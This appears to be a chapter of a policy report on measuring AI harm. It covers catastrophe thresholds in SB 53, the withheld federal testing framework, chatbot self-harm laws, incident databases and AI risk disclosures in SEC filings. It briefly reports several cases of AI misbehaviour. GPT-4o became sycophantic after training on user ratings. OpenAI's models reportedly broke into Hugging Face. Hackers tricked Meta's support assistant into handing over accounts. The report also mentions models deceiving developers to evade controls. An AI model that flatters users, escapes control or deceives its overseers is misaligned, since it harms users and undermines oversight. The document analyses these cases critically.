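In California, politics narrowed the scope of the state's expert report before anyone chose what to measure. Governor Newsom asked for expert advice in September 2024, the month he vetoed an earlier AI safety bill. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) understood his request to be about the most capable models, so *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concentrates on those. The report leaves out AI's effects on jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, though it acknowledges that both matter.

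SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk, what capability thresholds they use and how they reduce the risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

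The law lets a company choose its own thresholds and tests but makes the company's policy enforceable, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Both OpenAI and Anthropic keep their legal commitments in a separate document from their main policy. Anthropic says it does this so that its main policy can focus on the most serious risks.

California's SB 53 defines the harm that the framework must address. In OpenAI's restatement, a catastrophic risk includes a material contribution to "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damages or losses" from a "single incident". The statute also counts serious injuries towards the 50. New York's legislature first set the threshold in its RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but amendments lowered it to match California's. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

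| Document | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Existential threats, destabilisation of global systems and similar harms |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
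| EU AI Act | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, with no minimum number |

Like the company policies they grew out of, the state laws focus on sudden disasters, but they also cover smaller ones. A cyberattack that killed 300 people would count as catastrophic in California but would fall well short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

### Federal testing behind closed doors

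The United States has no federal law of this kind, but the White House has written a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models before release. It finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, as Allen explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The group then agreed to narrow its request to the framework's text, the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse, who the government's "trusted partners" are, and the legal authority for the arrangement.

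On 30 October the government refused to release any of its records on the AI pre-release review framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the official list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite the agreement in September.

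Outsiders therefore don't know which models the framework covers, which harms the government tests for or what happens when a model does badly, so they can't look for blind spots. The government's tests might be broader than the companies' tests, and officials with access to classified information could examine the nuclear risks that OpenAI says it can't fully study. But the framework might also cover little beyond hacking.

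Officials have good reason to keep test questions secret, because a developer could train its model on them and a criminal could learn from them. Neither concern justifies withholding the list of risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish their categories and describe their capability levels without revealing the tests.

Secrecy also makes it harder to judge whether the testers are independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported on 8 November that the administration had asked officials at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. If a political office delayed a model or let it through, the public would have no published standard to check the decision against.

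### One disaster or many small ones

The phrase "single incident" in the state laws greatly affects what they cover. SB 53's definition includes attacks on hospital computers and thefts of money by AI agents acting without human oversight, if a single incident does enough damage.

| Event | Incidents | Harm in each | Total harm | Above the level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on one large hospital network | 1 | 60 deaths | 60 deaths | Yes |
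| Attacks on separate clinics over a year | 60 | 1 death | 60 deaths | No |
| Theft from one bank | 1 | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion | Yes |
| Thefts from individual savers | 400,000 | $3,000 | $1.2 billion | No |

The totals within each pair are equal, but a framework has to address only the risk of the first event. Twenty attacks that each killed exactly 50 people would also not cross the threshold, though they would kill 1,000 people in total.

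A court might decide that a coordinated campaign against 60 clinics was one incident, which would close part of this gap. It could hardly treat crimes by unrelated people using the same model that way. The threshold does not make smaller harms legal. The clinics and the savers could still sue, and prosecutors could still charge anyone who directed the agents. But a developer would not have to consider such losses when assessing catastrophic risk under SB 53.

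SB 53's definition would still exclude some harms if it counted harm over a year instead of by incident. It also requires that the model helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that gave 60 people fatally wrong advice about their medicines would have done none of these, so the definition would not cover the deaths even if all 60 people died on the same day.

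Scattered deaths are also harder to notice. Sixty deaths at one hospital group would be national news, but if they were spread across many hospitals, a doctor who lost one patient during a computer failure might never hear of the other 59. The harms that the definition excludes are often the ones that most need to be counted together.

### Is the narrow focus justified?

Developers defend a high bar mainly by pointing to severity. OpenAI writes that it wants the worst risks to get attention in proportion to their size, and Google DeepMind (2025) makes a similar argument. The argument has some force. If AI created a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an engineered pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, far more than the 60 in the clinics. But nobody knows the probability. If it were one in ten million, the expected toll would be one death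 a year, and the clinics would be the larger harm.

A stronger argument is that some harms are irreversible. A company can withdraw a faulty product after the first few injuries, pay compensation and fix the fault, so society can learn from small harms as they happen. But nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading, so safeguards against it have to work before the first accident. Capability levels and tests before release are meant to ensure that they do.

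Testing capacity is also limited. A biological evaluation can require specialists, laboratory work and weeks of effort, and OpenAI notes that companies now release models more often than they used to. If a framework covered every harm that AI can cause, experts might examine each one superficially. A framework could do more good by covering a few categories of harm whose test results can delay a release than by covering forty that the company only reports on.

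These arguments support giving catastrophic risks priority, but they don't show that dispersed harms are mild or easy to reverse. Sixty deaths are irreversible, whether or not the product is fixed afterwards. OpenAI's fifth criterion is also more demanding than it looks, because a slow harm fails it whenever a feasible remedy exists, even if nobody applies it.

Google's treatment of manipulation suggests a better way to handle slow harms, which is to use less costly safeguards rather than none. Google acknowledges that manipulation does its damage more slowly than other misuse and that society can defend itself. It uses those facts to argue against costly measures to prevent model theft, but still keeps manipulation as a risk category.

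The argument from capacity is weaker for many dispersed harms, because people without training in biology can find them by collecting complaints and reports of injuries after release and looking for patterns. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California set up a system for reporting such events, partly so that existing regulators could act on what it uncovered. Holmström and Milgrom's advice to separate the jobs applies here, since a different team could do this work without taking anyone away from the tests for weapons.

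Bommasani and colleagues also advised lawmakers to decide what a policy should achieve before choosing its threshold, and to be ready to replace the metric as well as adjust its value. SB 53's threshold of 50 people in a single incident is reasonable for preventing mass-casualty attacks, though it would be a poor choice for protecting the public from AI in general, which the law doesn't claim to do.

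The companies' frameworks have begun to cover less severe harm, but only in some categories. In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one level for weapons and one for models that might evade human control. It did not set one for manipulation, where harm is most likely to accumulate in small amounts, though it may add more levels as its research develops.

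## Self-harm and emotional reliance on chatbots

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot excessively agreeable, a fault researchers call sycophancy. When one user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

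### A release that passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake. In the later stages of training, the company has a model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to produce more of what scores well. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like being agreed with, so these ratings can favour flattery. OpenAI believes this change and others together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

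Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests and tried the update on a small number of users, and both sets of results looked good. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but that work was not part of the release process. OpenAI relied on the good test results and released the update. It later wrote that the testers had been picking up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

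The episode involved both distortion and neglect. Thumbs-up ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, and training on them made them less reliable. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was likely to favour the flattery that the training had encouraged. No release test measured sycophancy directly.

This is unusually direct evidence that a missing metric can change a decision. OpenAI considered holding the update back but released it because the results it had were positive. However, it withdrew the update within days, after looking at early feedback and usage, and before it had a test for sycophancy. It has since promised to block launches over problems like this even when it can measure them only roughly.

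### Deaths, lawsuits and a bill

California legislators were by then working on SB 243, a bill about companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis describes the deaths of a Belgian father and of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. Setzer had spent months talking to a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*, and a wrongful-death suit followed in October 2024. The committee also cited the GPT-4o episode as evidence that general-purpose chatbots could do similar harm.

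News of the best-known lawsuit broke on 26 August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that year, allege that ChatGPT went from helping him with homework to acting as his "suicide coach", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026). A week after the news broke, OpenAI announced a 120-day safety plan to route some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model and take advice from more than 90 physicians, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

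Bloomberg Government's *Children Safety Restrictions on AI Chatbots Passed in California* (2025) reported that the legislature passed SB 243 on 11 September. The same day, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and limit their chatbots' effects on children. Governor Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October. He vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept companion chatbots from children if the chatbots were foreseeably capable of harm such as encouraging suicide. He thought that bill might amount to a total ban.

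### The number California chose

SB 243 bars operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These duties do not depend on a score or a reporting threshold.

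The law does create a metric, but a much weaker one than the July draft proposed.

| | Draft, July 2025 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Annual count of suicidal thoughts detected in users | Yes | No |
| Annual count of times the chatbot brought up suicide | Yes | No |
| Annual count of referrals to crisis services | No | Yes, from July 2027 |
| Independent audits with a public summary | Yes | No |

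Trade groups argued that the reports and audits would cost general-purpose developers a lot without making users much safer. The committee replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal thoughts, so they presumably knew how often those systems detected them.

The referral count required by California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is hard to interpret. Suppose 1,000 people in crisis use each of two chatbots. One chatbot recognises 900 of them and reports 900 referrals, while the other recognises 200 and reports 200. A reader who took a low number as a sign of safety would prefer the worse chatbot. The count could also rise because more people used the product or it offered a hotline to people who didn't need one. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but the Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance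 on which methods are suitable.

The draft's second count would have come closer to what Raine's parents allege. ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in Raine's conversations, about six times as often as he did, according to the Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks (2026). But that count is also flawed, because it would rise whenever a chatbot asked a distressed person whether they were thinking about suicide, as a good counsellor might.

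### How OpenAI estimated the number of users at risk

Two weeks after Newsom signed the law, the company published OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, a figure The Decoder used, that is

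800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week.

OpenAI gave the same percentage for people who may be growing more emotionally attached to ChatGPT, and 0.07%, or 560,000 people, for possible signs of psychosis or mania. The categories overlap, so adding the three figures would count some people more than once.

OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed guides to what such conversations look like and searching for them in ordinary use. It acknowledges that it must accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. When cases are rare, even a tiny error rate matters. The invented figures below show how a detector could flag the same number of people in two very different situations.

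| | 800,000 people show signs | 2 million people show signs |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 640,000 (80%) | 1.1 million (55%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 560,000 (0.07% of everyone else) | 100,000 (0.0125% of everyone else) |
| Total flagged | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

OpenAI did not give its detector's error rates with the estimate, so readers can't tell how far the true number might be from 1.2 million. The estimate also excludes people who never mention their plans to ChatGPT. It covers a single week, and multiplying it by 52 would not give a yearly total because some people would be counted many times.

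Even a perfect count of ChatGPT users in distress would not show whether the chatbot caused their distress. Some people turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal, and it may help some of them. If ChatGPT became better at supporting people in crisis, more of them might use it, and the percentage of users in crisis could rise while the harm fell. To measure the chatbot's effect, researchers would need to know how similar people fare without it.

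### The new tests and their limits

OpenAI's standard safety tests already covered suicide and self-harm. In October 2025, the company said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to those tests for future models. It also reported how often two versions of GPT-5 gave acceptable answers in sets of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations.

| Subject | Earlier GPT-5 | October 2025 GPT-5 |
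|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar problems | 27% | 92% |

OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations about suicide that it chose because earlier models were likely to fail in them, so the 9% rate of unacceptable answers is not the share of suicidal users ChatGPT fails. OpenAI estimates that unacceptable answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use. It did not publish the rate before or after, so the reduction can't be converted into a number of people.

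OpenAI also decided what counts as an acceptable answer, with advice from clinicians. When clinicians rated answers themselves, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. They still found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm from the new model than from GPT-4o, so the improvement probably didn't come entirely from training the model to satisfy OpenAI's own scoring system.

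Long conversations are a known weakness, and OpenAI built a separate test for them, in which its latest models were more than 95% reliable. The risk this implies depends on whether the figure counts whole conversations or single replies. One in twenty conversations fails if 95% is the rate for whole conversations, but if it is the rate for each reply and failures are independent, a conversation with 20 sensitive replies has a 64% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.95^20). Setzer and Raine reportedly talked to chatbots for weeks or months, which is longer than most tests can imitate.

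The October figures combine all ages, so parents and legislators can't tell how many of the 1.2 million were children or whether ChatGPT handled their conversations worse than adults'. The figures also cover only the chat itself. A test can record that ChatGPT offered a hotline number, but not whether the person called it or was alive a month later.

Other developers, including Anthropic, now publish results in this area. But each company writes its own tests, and OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with its past ones. These figures can help a company compare two versions of a model, but parents can't yet use them to judge which company's chatbot is safer.

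### Adam's Law and the other states

On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a second California law, named after Adam Raine. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), most of the law's duties begin in July 2027. An operator must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For children, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications are off by default. The default time limits are one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change them.

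Holmström and Milgrom recommend constraints like these limits when performance is hard to measure, and nobody has to measure a child's emotional dependence to switch off a notification. The daily limit restricts time, which is only a proxy for dependence. It also applies to each operator separately, so a child could spend two hours with one company's chatbot and then open another's.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) also requires operators to take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from flattering excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, they must assess its risks to children and summarise their test results for each type of harm. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. This should discourage companies from relying on one convenient score, although the law sets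 no minimum result.

The public will see less of this information than it would have under earlier drafts. One version would have required the Attorney General to publish an annual report with compliance rates and to give qualified researchers access to anonymised audit data, according to the California Legislature. The final law keeps independent audits, but the Attorney General can obtain an audit report only for cause and must keep it confidential, as the bill digests collected by CalMatters (2026) show. In both chatbot laws, California legislators kept most of the conduct rules but dropped much of the public measurement.

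*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, and that nine of those laws take effect in 2027. All twelve require operators to detect suicidal talk and refer users to help. Connecticut also forbids companies to offer minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

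Companies have also influenced these laws. OpenAI supported Adam's Law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to write the rules to exempt some of their key products. If a product falls outside a law's definition, that law doesn't require the company to protect the product's users or to report.

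### What lawsuits reach

Families and users have kept suing OpenAI. In June 2026 a Canadian mother alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In July a man with bipolar disorder sued, alleging that ChatGPT had deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide (Law360, *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*). On 16 October the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

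These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people were harmed, because a family usually has to find the conversations before it can suspect a chatbot. But a court can examine one person's messages and medical history in detail to assess whether the chatbot caused the harm, which OpenAI's percentages don't show.

Lawsuits can also reach harms that the new metrics miss. The parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A person who asks how to take fewer pills may show no sign of wanting to die, so a suicide detector may not flag the conversation and California's count of crisis referrals may not include it. Adam's Law restricts chatbots from trying to treat health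 problems, but only for children.

### Whether the metric came first

For suicide, the rule came before the public metric. SB 243 passed the legislature more than six weeks before OpenAI published its estimates. Newsom signed Adam's Law almost ten months before the first reports under SB 243 were due. Legislators relied on the cases of individual people who had died, which were easy to understand and included a written record of what the chatbot had said.

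Private measurement did come earlier. OpenAI was testing answers about suicide before the April 2025 update, and the Assembly committee argued that reporting was feasible because companies already had detection systems. Requiring every operator to respond to suicidal users would have been harder if nobody had known how to recognise them. The published estimates may also have added to the pressure for the 2026 laws, but the lawsuits and the GPT-4o episode were already creating pressure for them.

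By contrast, OpenAI has published an estimate of how common emotional reliance among adults may be and now tests for it, but most state rules against manipulation and dependence protect only minors. The July 2025 draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from using unpredictable rewards to keep users of any age engaged. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill in September and did not restore it after OpenAI published its estimate the following month.

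## Incident records and company risk filings

California's legislators wrote their chatbot laws in response to a few well-documented deaths, without a published rate of harm. Several organisations collect such cases, and their records can reveal some harms that other metrics miss, because a harm can be recorded before anyone has chosen a unit to measure it. Someone still has to define an incident, and the EU, California and the public databases define it differently.

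### What counts as an incident

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to actual harm. It defines a hazard as an event that could cause harm. Its broad list of harms includes violations of human rights and harm to communities.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report only "serious incidents". These are deaths or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The Act doesn't specify that a breach of rights has to be serious, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit reporting to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Commission wants to keep authorities from receiving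 too many reports that need no action.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any death or injury caused by losing control of a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (its trained parameters). They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The law had not covered that break-in, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

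Suppose a welfare agency buys fraud-detection software that wrongly stops payments to 3,000 families, most of them of foreign origin. The table shows how each system would handle this case and three others.

| Event | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | SB 53 | Public databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly stops benefits for 3,000 families | Reportable | Not reportable | One incident, if someone publicises it |
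| The same software does this to three families | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | One incident, if someone publicises it |
| A high-risk AI safety component in a lift fails and kills one passenger | Reportable | Not reportable, unless a covered model was out of control or someone had accessed its weights | One incident, if someone publicises it |
| A change to Google's search algorithms cuts traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80% | Not reportable | Not reportable | One incident |

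The last case really happened, in November 2024. The EU rule would not have covered it because search ranking is not on the high-risk list and the news sites were outside the EU. The lift would be treated differently from a medical device, because for medical devices this duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, not a patient's death.

In the benefits case, the agency would have to tell its supplier, and the supplier would have to report the incident to a national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a disruption of critical infrastructure. A supplier that never compares outcomes between groups might not become aware of the bias, although the Act also requires suppliers to monitor their systems after sale.

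The EU duty has little practical effect yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the 2026 amendments postponed the part of the Act that classifies and regulates high-risk systems. The reporting duty is in another chapter and may already formally apply, but it will cover few if any systems until December 2027. An agency that already uses fraud-detection software may have until August 2030 to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers of systemic-risk models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but fraud-detection software would rarely be such a model.

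Outsiders will see little of what companies report. The EU's reports go to authorities. California exempts its reports from public-records requests, although the state must produce an anonymised summary each year from January 2027, according to Counsel Stack's text of the law. Researchers who want to study individual cases therefore depend on the public databases.

### Counting incidents and reading filings

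*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines three of these databases. Editors select the cases for the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports automatically. Removing hazards and duplicates left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor.

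They counted each harmful event or continuing episode, together with any lawsuit that followed, as one incident. The harm to the 3,000 families would therefore count once, as does the November 2024 case in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die.

The researchers then asked whether the companies involved had warned investors about such harms. Companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This rule is called financial materiality. Its defenders argue that it also covers harm to other people, because such harm eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers. Double materiality also requires companies to report their effects on other people, even when those effects never cost the company money.

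SEC filings are public, and companies can be liable for misleading statements in them. The filings may also affect how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

The team collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and classified the incidents and the warnings in the filings by 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and false information. For each incident, they checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk before the harm began, and whether it had done so by its next regular filing. Gemini's message to the student matched a warning about "harmful content" that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had published that January, but nothing in Alphabet's filings matched the harm to the Turkish news sites.

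A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, did most of the classification and had to support each label with a quotation. Its labels closely matched a human coder's on 100 incidents, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On 100 passages from filings, kappa was 0.89. A smaller Claude model reclassified a tenth of the incidents and agreed well on the type of risk but less consistently on who had deployed the system. The human checks are better evidence than the agreement between the two models, because models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

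Only 2,230 of the incidents involved a company that files with the SEC, and 1,901 of those had suitable filings both before and after.

| Company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

### What the filings left out

The undisclosed half was spread unevenly across types of harm. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, in which software makes errors, breaks down or comes under attack. They covered the risk types of only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation, mass surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable news and the concentration of power.

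| Type of harm | Undisclosed, earlier years | Undisclosed, recent years |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination against groups, and toxic content about them | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |
| All matched incidents | 68% (2022) | 26% (first half of 2026) |

The overall average of one half therefore no longer describes current filings well, though filings still omit social system harms about as often as before.

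Companies have disclosed more, but not in much more detail. Two models reread the matched warnings for 94 of the incidents that companies had disclosed before and after, and each judged that the warning described the right kind of harm in 89 cases. But almost half of those warnings were general sentences about the company's AI, so a stricter test would have found less disclosure. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as disclosing the risk that its Bing chatbot would invent facts.

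Companies also rarely wrote about an incident afterwards. Where they had already disclosed the type of risk, 45% left the passage unchanged in their next filing and another 44% changed it without adding anything about that risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts. In its next filing, Meta wrote more about the risks of AI agents but did not acknowledge that one of them had already caused harm.

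The results also depend on how precisely a warning has to match. Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven broad groups of risk instead of 24 types, and then counted a warning about any AI harm as a match.

| A match requires | All incidents undisclosed | System failures | Social system harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 types | 50% | 33% | 98% |
| The same one of seven groups | 42% | 33% | 58% |
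| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

When harms are matched by seven groups, a warning that a chatbot might give inaccurate answers counts as disclosing damage to the supply of news, because both belong to "misinformation". For that reason, the researchers reasonably prefer the finer match. The 26% in the last row is harder to dispute, because those companies had disclosed no AI harm of any kind, before or after the incident.

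The finer match may still exaggerate the gap between system failures and social system harms. Alphabet's filing in force in November 2024 warned that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", but this did not count as disclosing any of the 24 types because it was not about a particular harm. Microsoft's remark about flawed algorithms is nearly as vague but did count, because it is easier to assign to a type. The gap is probably real, since social system harms were omitted more often at every level of matching. However, the 2% figure partly reflects how easily vague language can be assigned to each category.

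### Does disclosure follow accountability?

Allmendinger and colleagues argue that a harm appears in the filings when somebody can make the company pay for it. A person whose private data leaks can complain or sue, but no particular person has a claim when the news available to a whole country gets worse.

Differences within individual companies support this account. Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. Microsoft's figures were 60% and none, and Meta's were 61% and 4%. The researchers also shuffled the risk types at random among each company's incidents in the same year, to estimate how often companies would have disclosed the risk beforehand if the kind of harm made no difference. The estimate for social system harms was 29%, and the actual rate was 1%.

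Tesla's filings fit this account too. The company began warning investors about its driver-assistance features in February 2016, five years before federal regulators ordered companies to report crashes involving such features. A crash has an identifiable victim and an obvious company to sue, so Tesla had reason to disclose the risk before there was an official count.

Other results fit the accountability account less well. Across the whole period, filings omitted the risk types of 42% of fraud incidents but 55% to 64% of those involving discrimination or privacy. The account would predict the opposite order, because victims of discrimination can often sue the company responsible, while American law largely shields online platforms from liability for scams that other people post. Part of the difference may be due to timing, if more of the fraud took place after companies had broadened their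 warnings.

In December 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident mentioned no AI harm. The workers were identifiable, and workplace injuries can cost an employer money, but not enough to matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon. A $10 million settlement would equal 10% of annual revenue for a company with $100 million in sales, but only 0.002% for one with $500 billion. Disclosure rules based on financial materiality can therefore exempt the largest companies from disclosing a harm that a small competitor would have to report.

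The timing of disclosures is the biggest problem for the idea that accountability drives companies to disclose a risk after an incident exposes them to it. Allmendinger and colleagues found 972 occasions on which a company first disclosed a type of risk, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Almost all the additions (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, and many companies added several risks at about the same time. New European laws arrived in the same period, but the researchers think a shared shock explains the pattern better than any single rule.

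Companies may have adopted a standard list of AI risks as the technology became well known, and their lawyers may have limited that list to risks that could plausibly lead to a claim. This would explain both the sudden increase and the continued absence of social system harms. The study can't confirm this explanation because the researchers observed what companies disclosed, not what incidents cost them. An undisclosed incident might have cost the company nothing, or the company might have kept quiet about a real cost. An omission also doesn't show that a company broke the law, since companies have to disclose only material risks.

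Double materiality would also require Alphabet to consider what its search changes did to Turkish publishers and their readers, but the harm might still go unreported. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU's sustainability standards, which use double materiality, have ten topics, none specifically about AI. Companies reporting under them are also less likely to treat harm to surrounding communities as material than harm to workers or customers. The company still judges which effects are important, and the people with the least power over it may again be left out.

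### Who gets into the record

The databases depend on news coverage, so they contain more incidents involving large companies and English-speaking countries. A benefits system that rejects claims in a small town may go unrecorded if no news outlet covers it. Allmendinger and colleagues' sample is narrower still, because five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The sample excludes OpenAI because the company doesn't file with the SEC, although the databases link OpenAI to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

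Deliberate misuse also makes up a much smaller share of the matched incidents (8%) than of all recorded incidents (43%). In many cases of fraud or sexual deepfakes, nobody knows whose AI system the offender used, so researchers have no company filings to check.

Slow harms are difficult to record as events. Where researchers knew both when a harm began and the date a database listed for it, the typical gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it was at least 485 days. These figures cover only harms that someone eventually noticed. A gradual increase in emotional reliance on chatbots, or a town's falling water table, may never produce a single event for a journalist to report.

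### Counts without a denominator

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming safer. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, systems may be failing more often, journalists may be paying more attention, or people may be using AI twice as much. Santoro (2026) argues in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that regulators can't tell these explanations apart without a denominator, the number of opportunities for the harm to occur.

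Regulators can calculate incident rates mainly for self-driving cars, where they can divide crashes by miles driven and compare companies. For deepfakes, nobody has agreed whether to divide by the number of files generated, the number of people who see them or something else. Hospitals have several plausible denominators, so if two hospitals that use AI each record 20 cases of harm to patients in a year, the choice of denominator can change which one looks safer.

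| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI outputs, including those no doctor sees | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Harm per 100,000 outputs | 2 | 5 |
| Decisions in which a doctor responded to AI advice | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Harm per 10,000 decisions | 4 | 4 |
| Patient visits involving AI | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Harm per 10,000 visits | 20 | 10 |

Hospital A looks safer per output, Hospital B looks safer per visit, and the two look the same per decision. Santoro thinks decisions can be measured in principle, but most hospitals' records don't mark which ones involved AI. None of these rates would show that AI caused the harm, which would require comparing the patients with similar ones treated without it. Each rate would also need to be broken down by groups such as race and sex.

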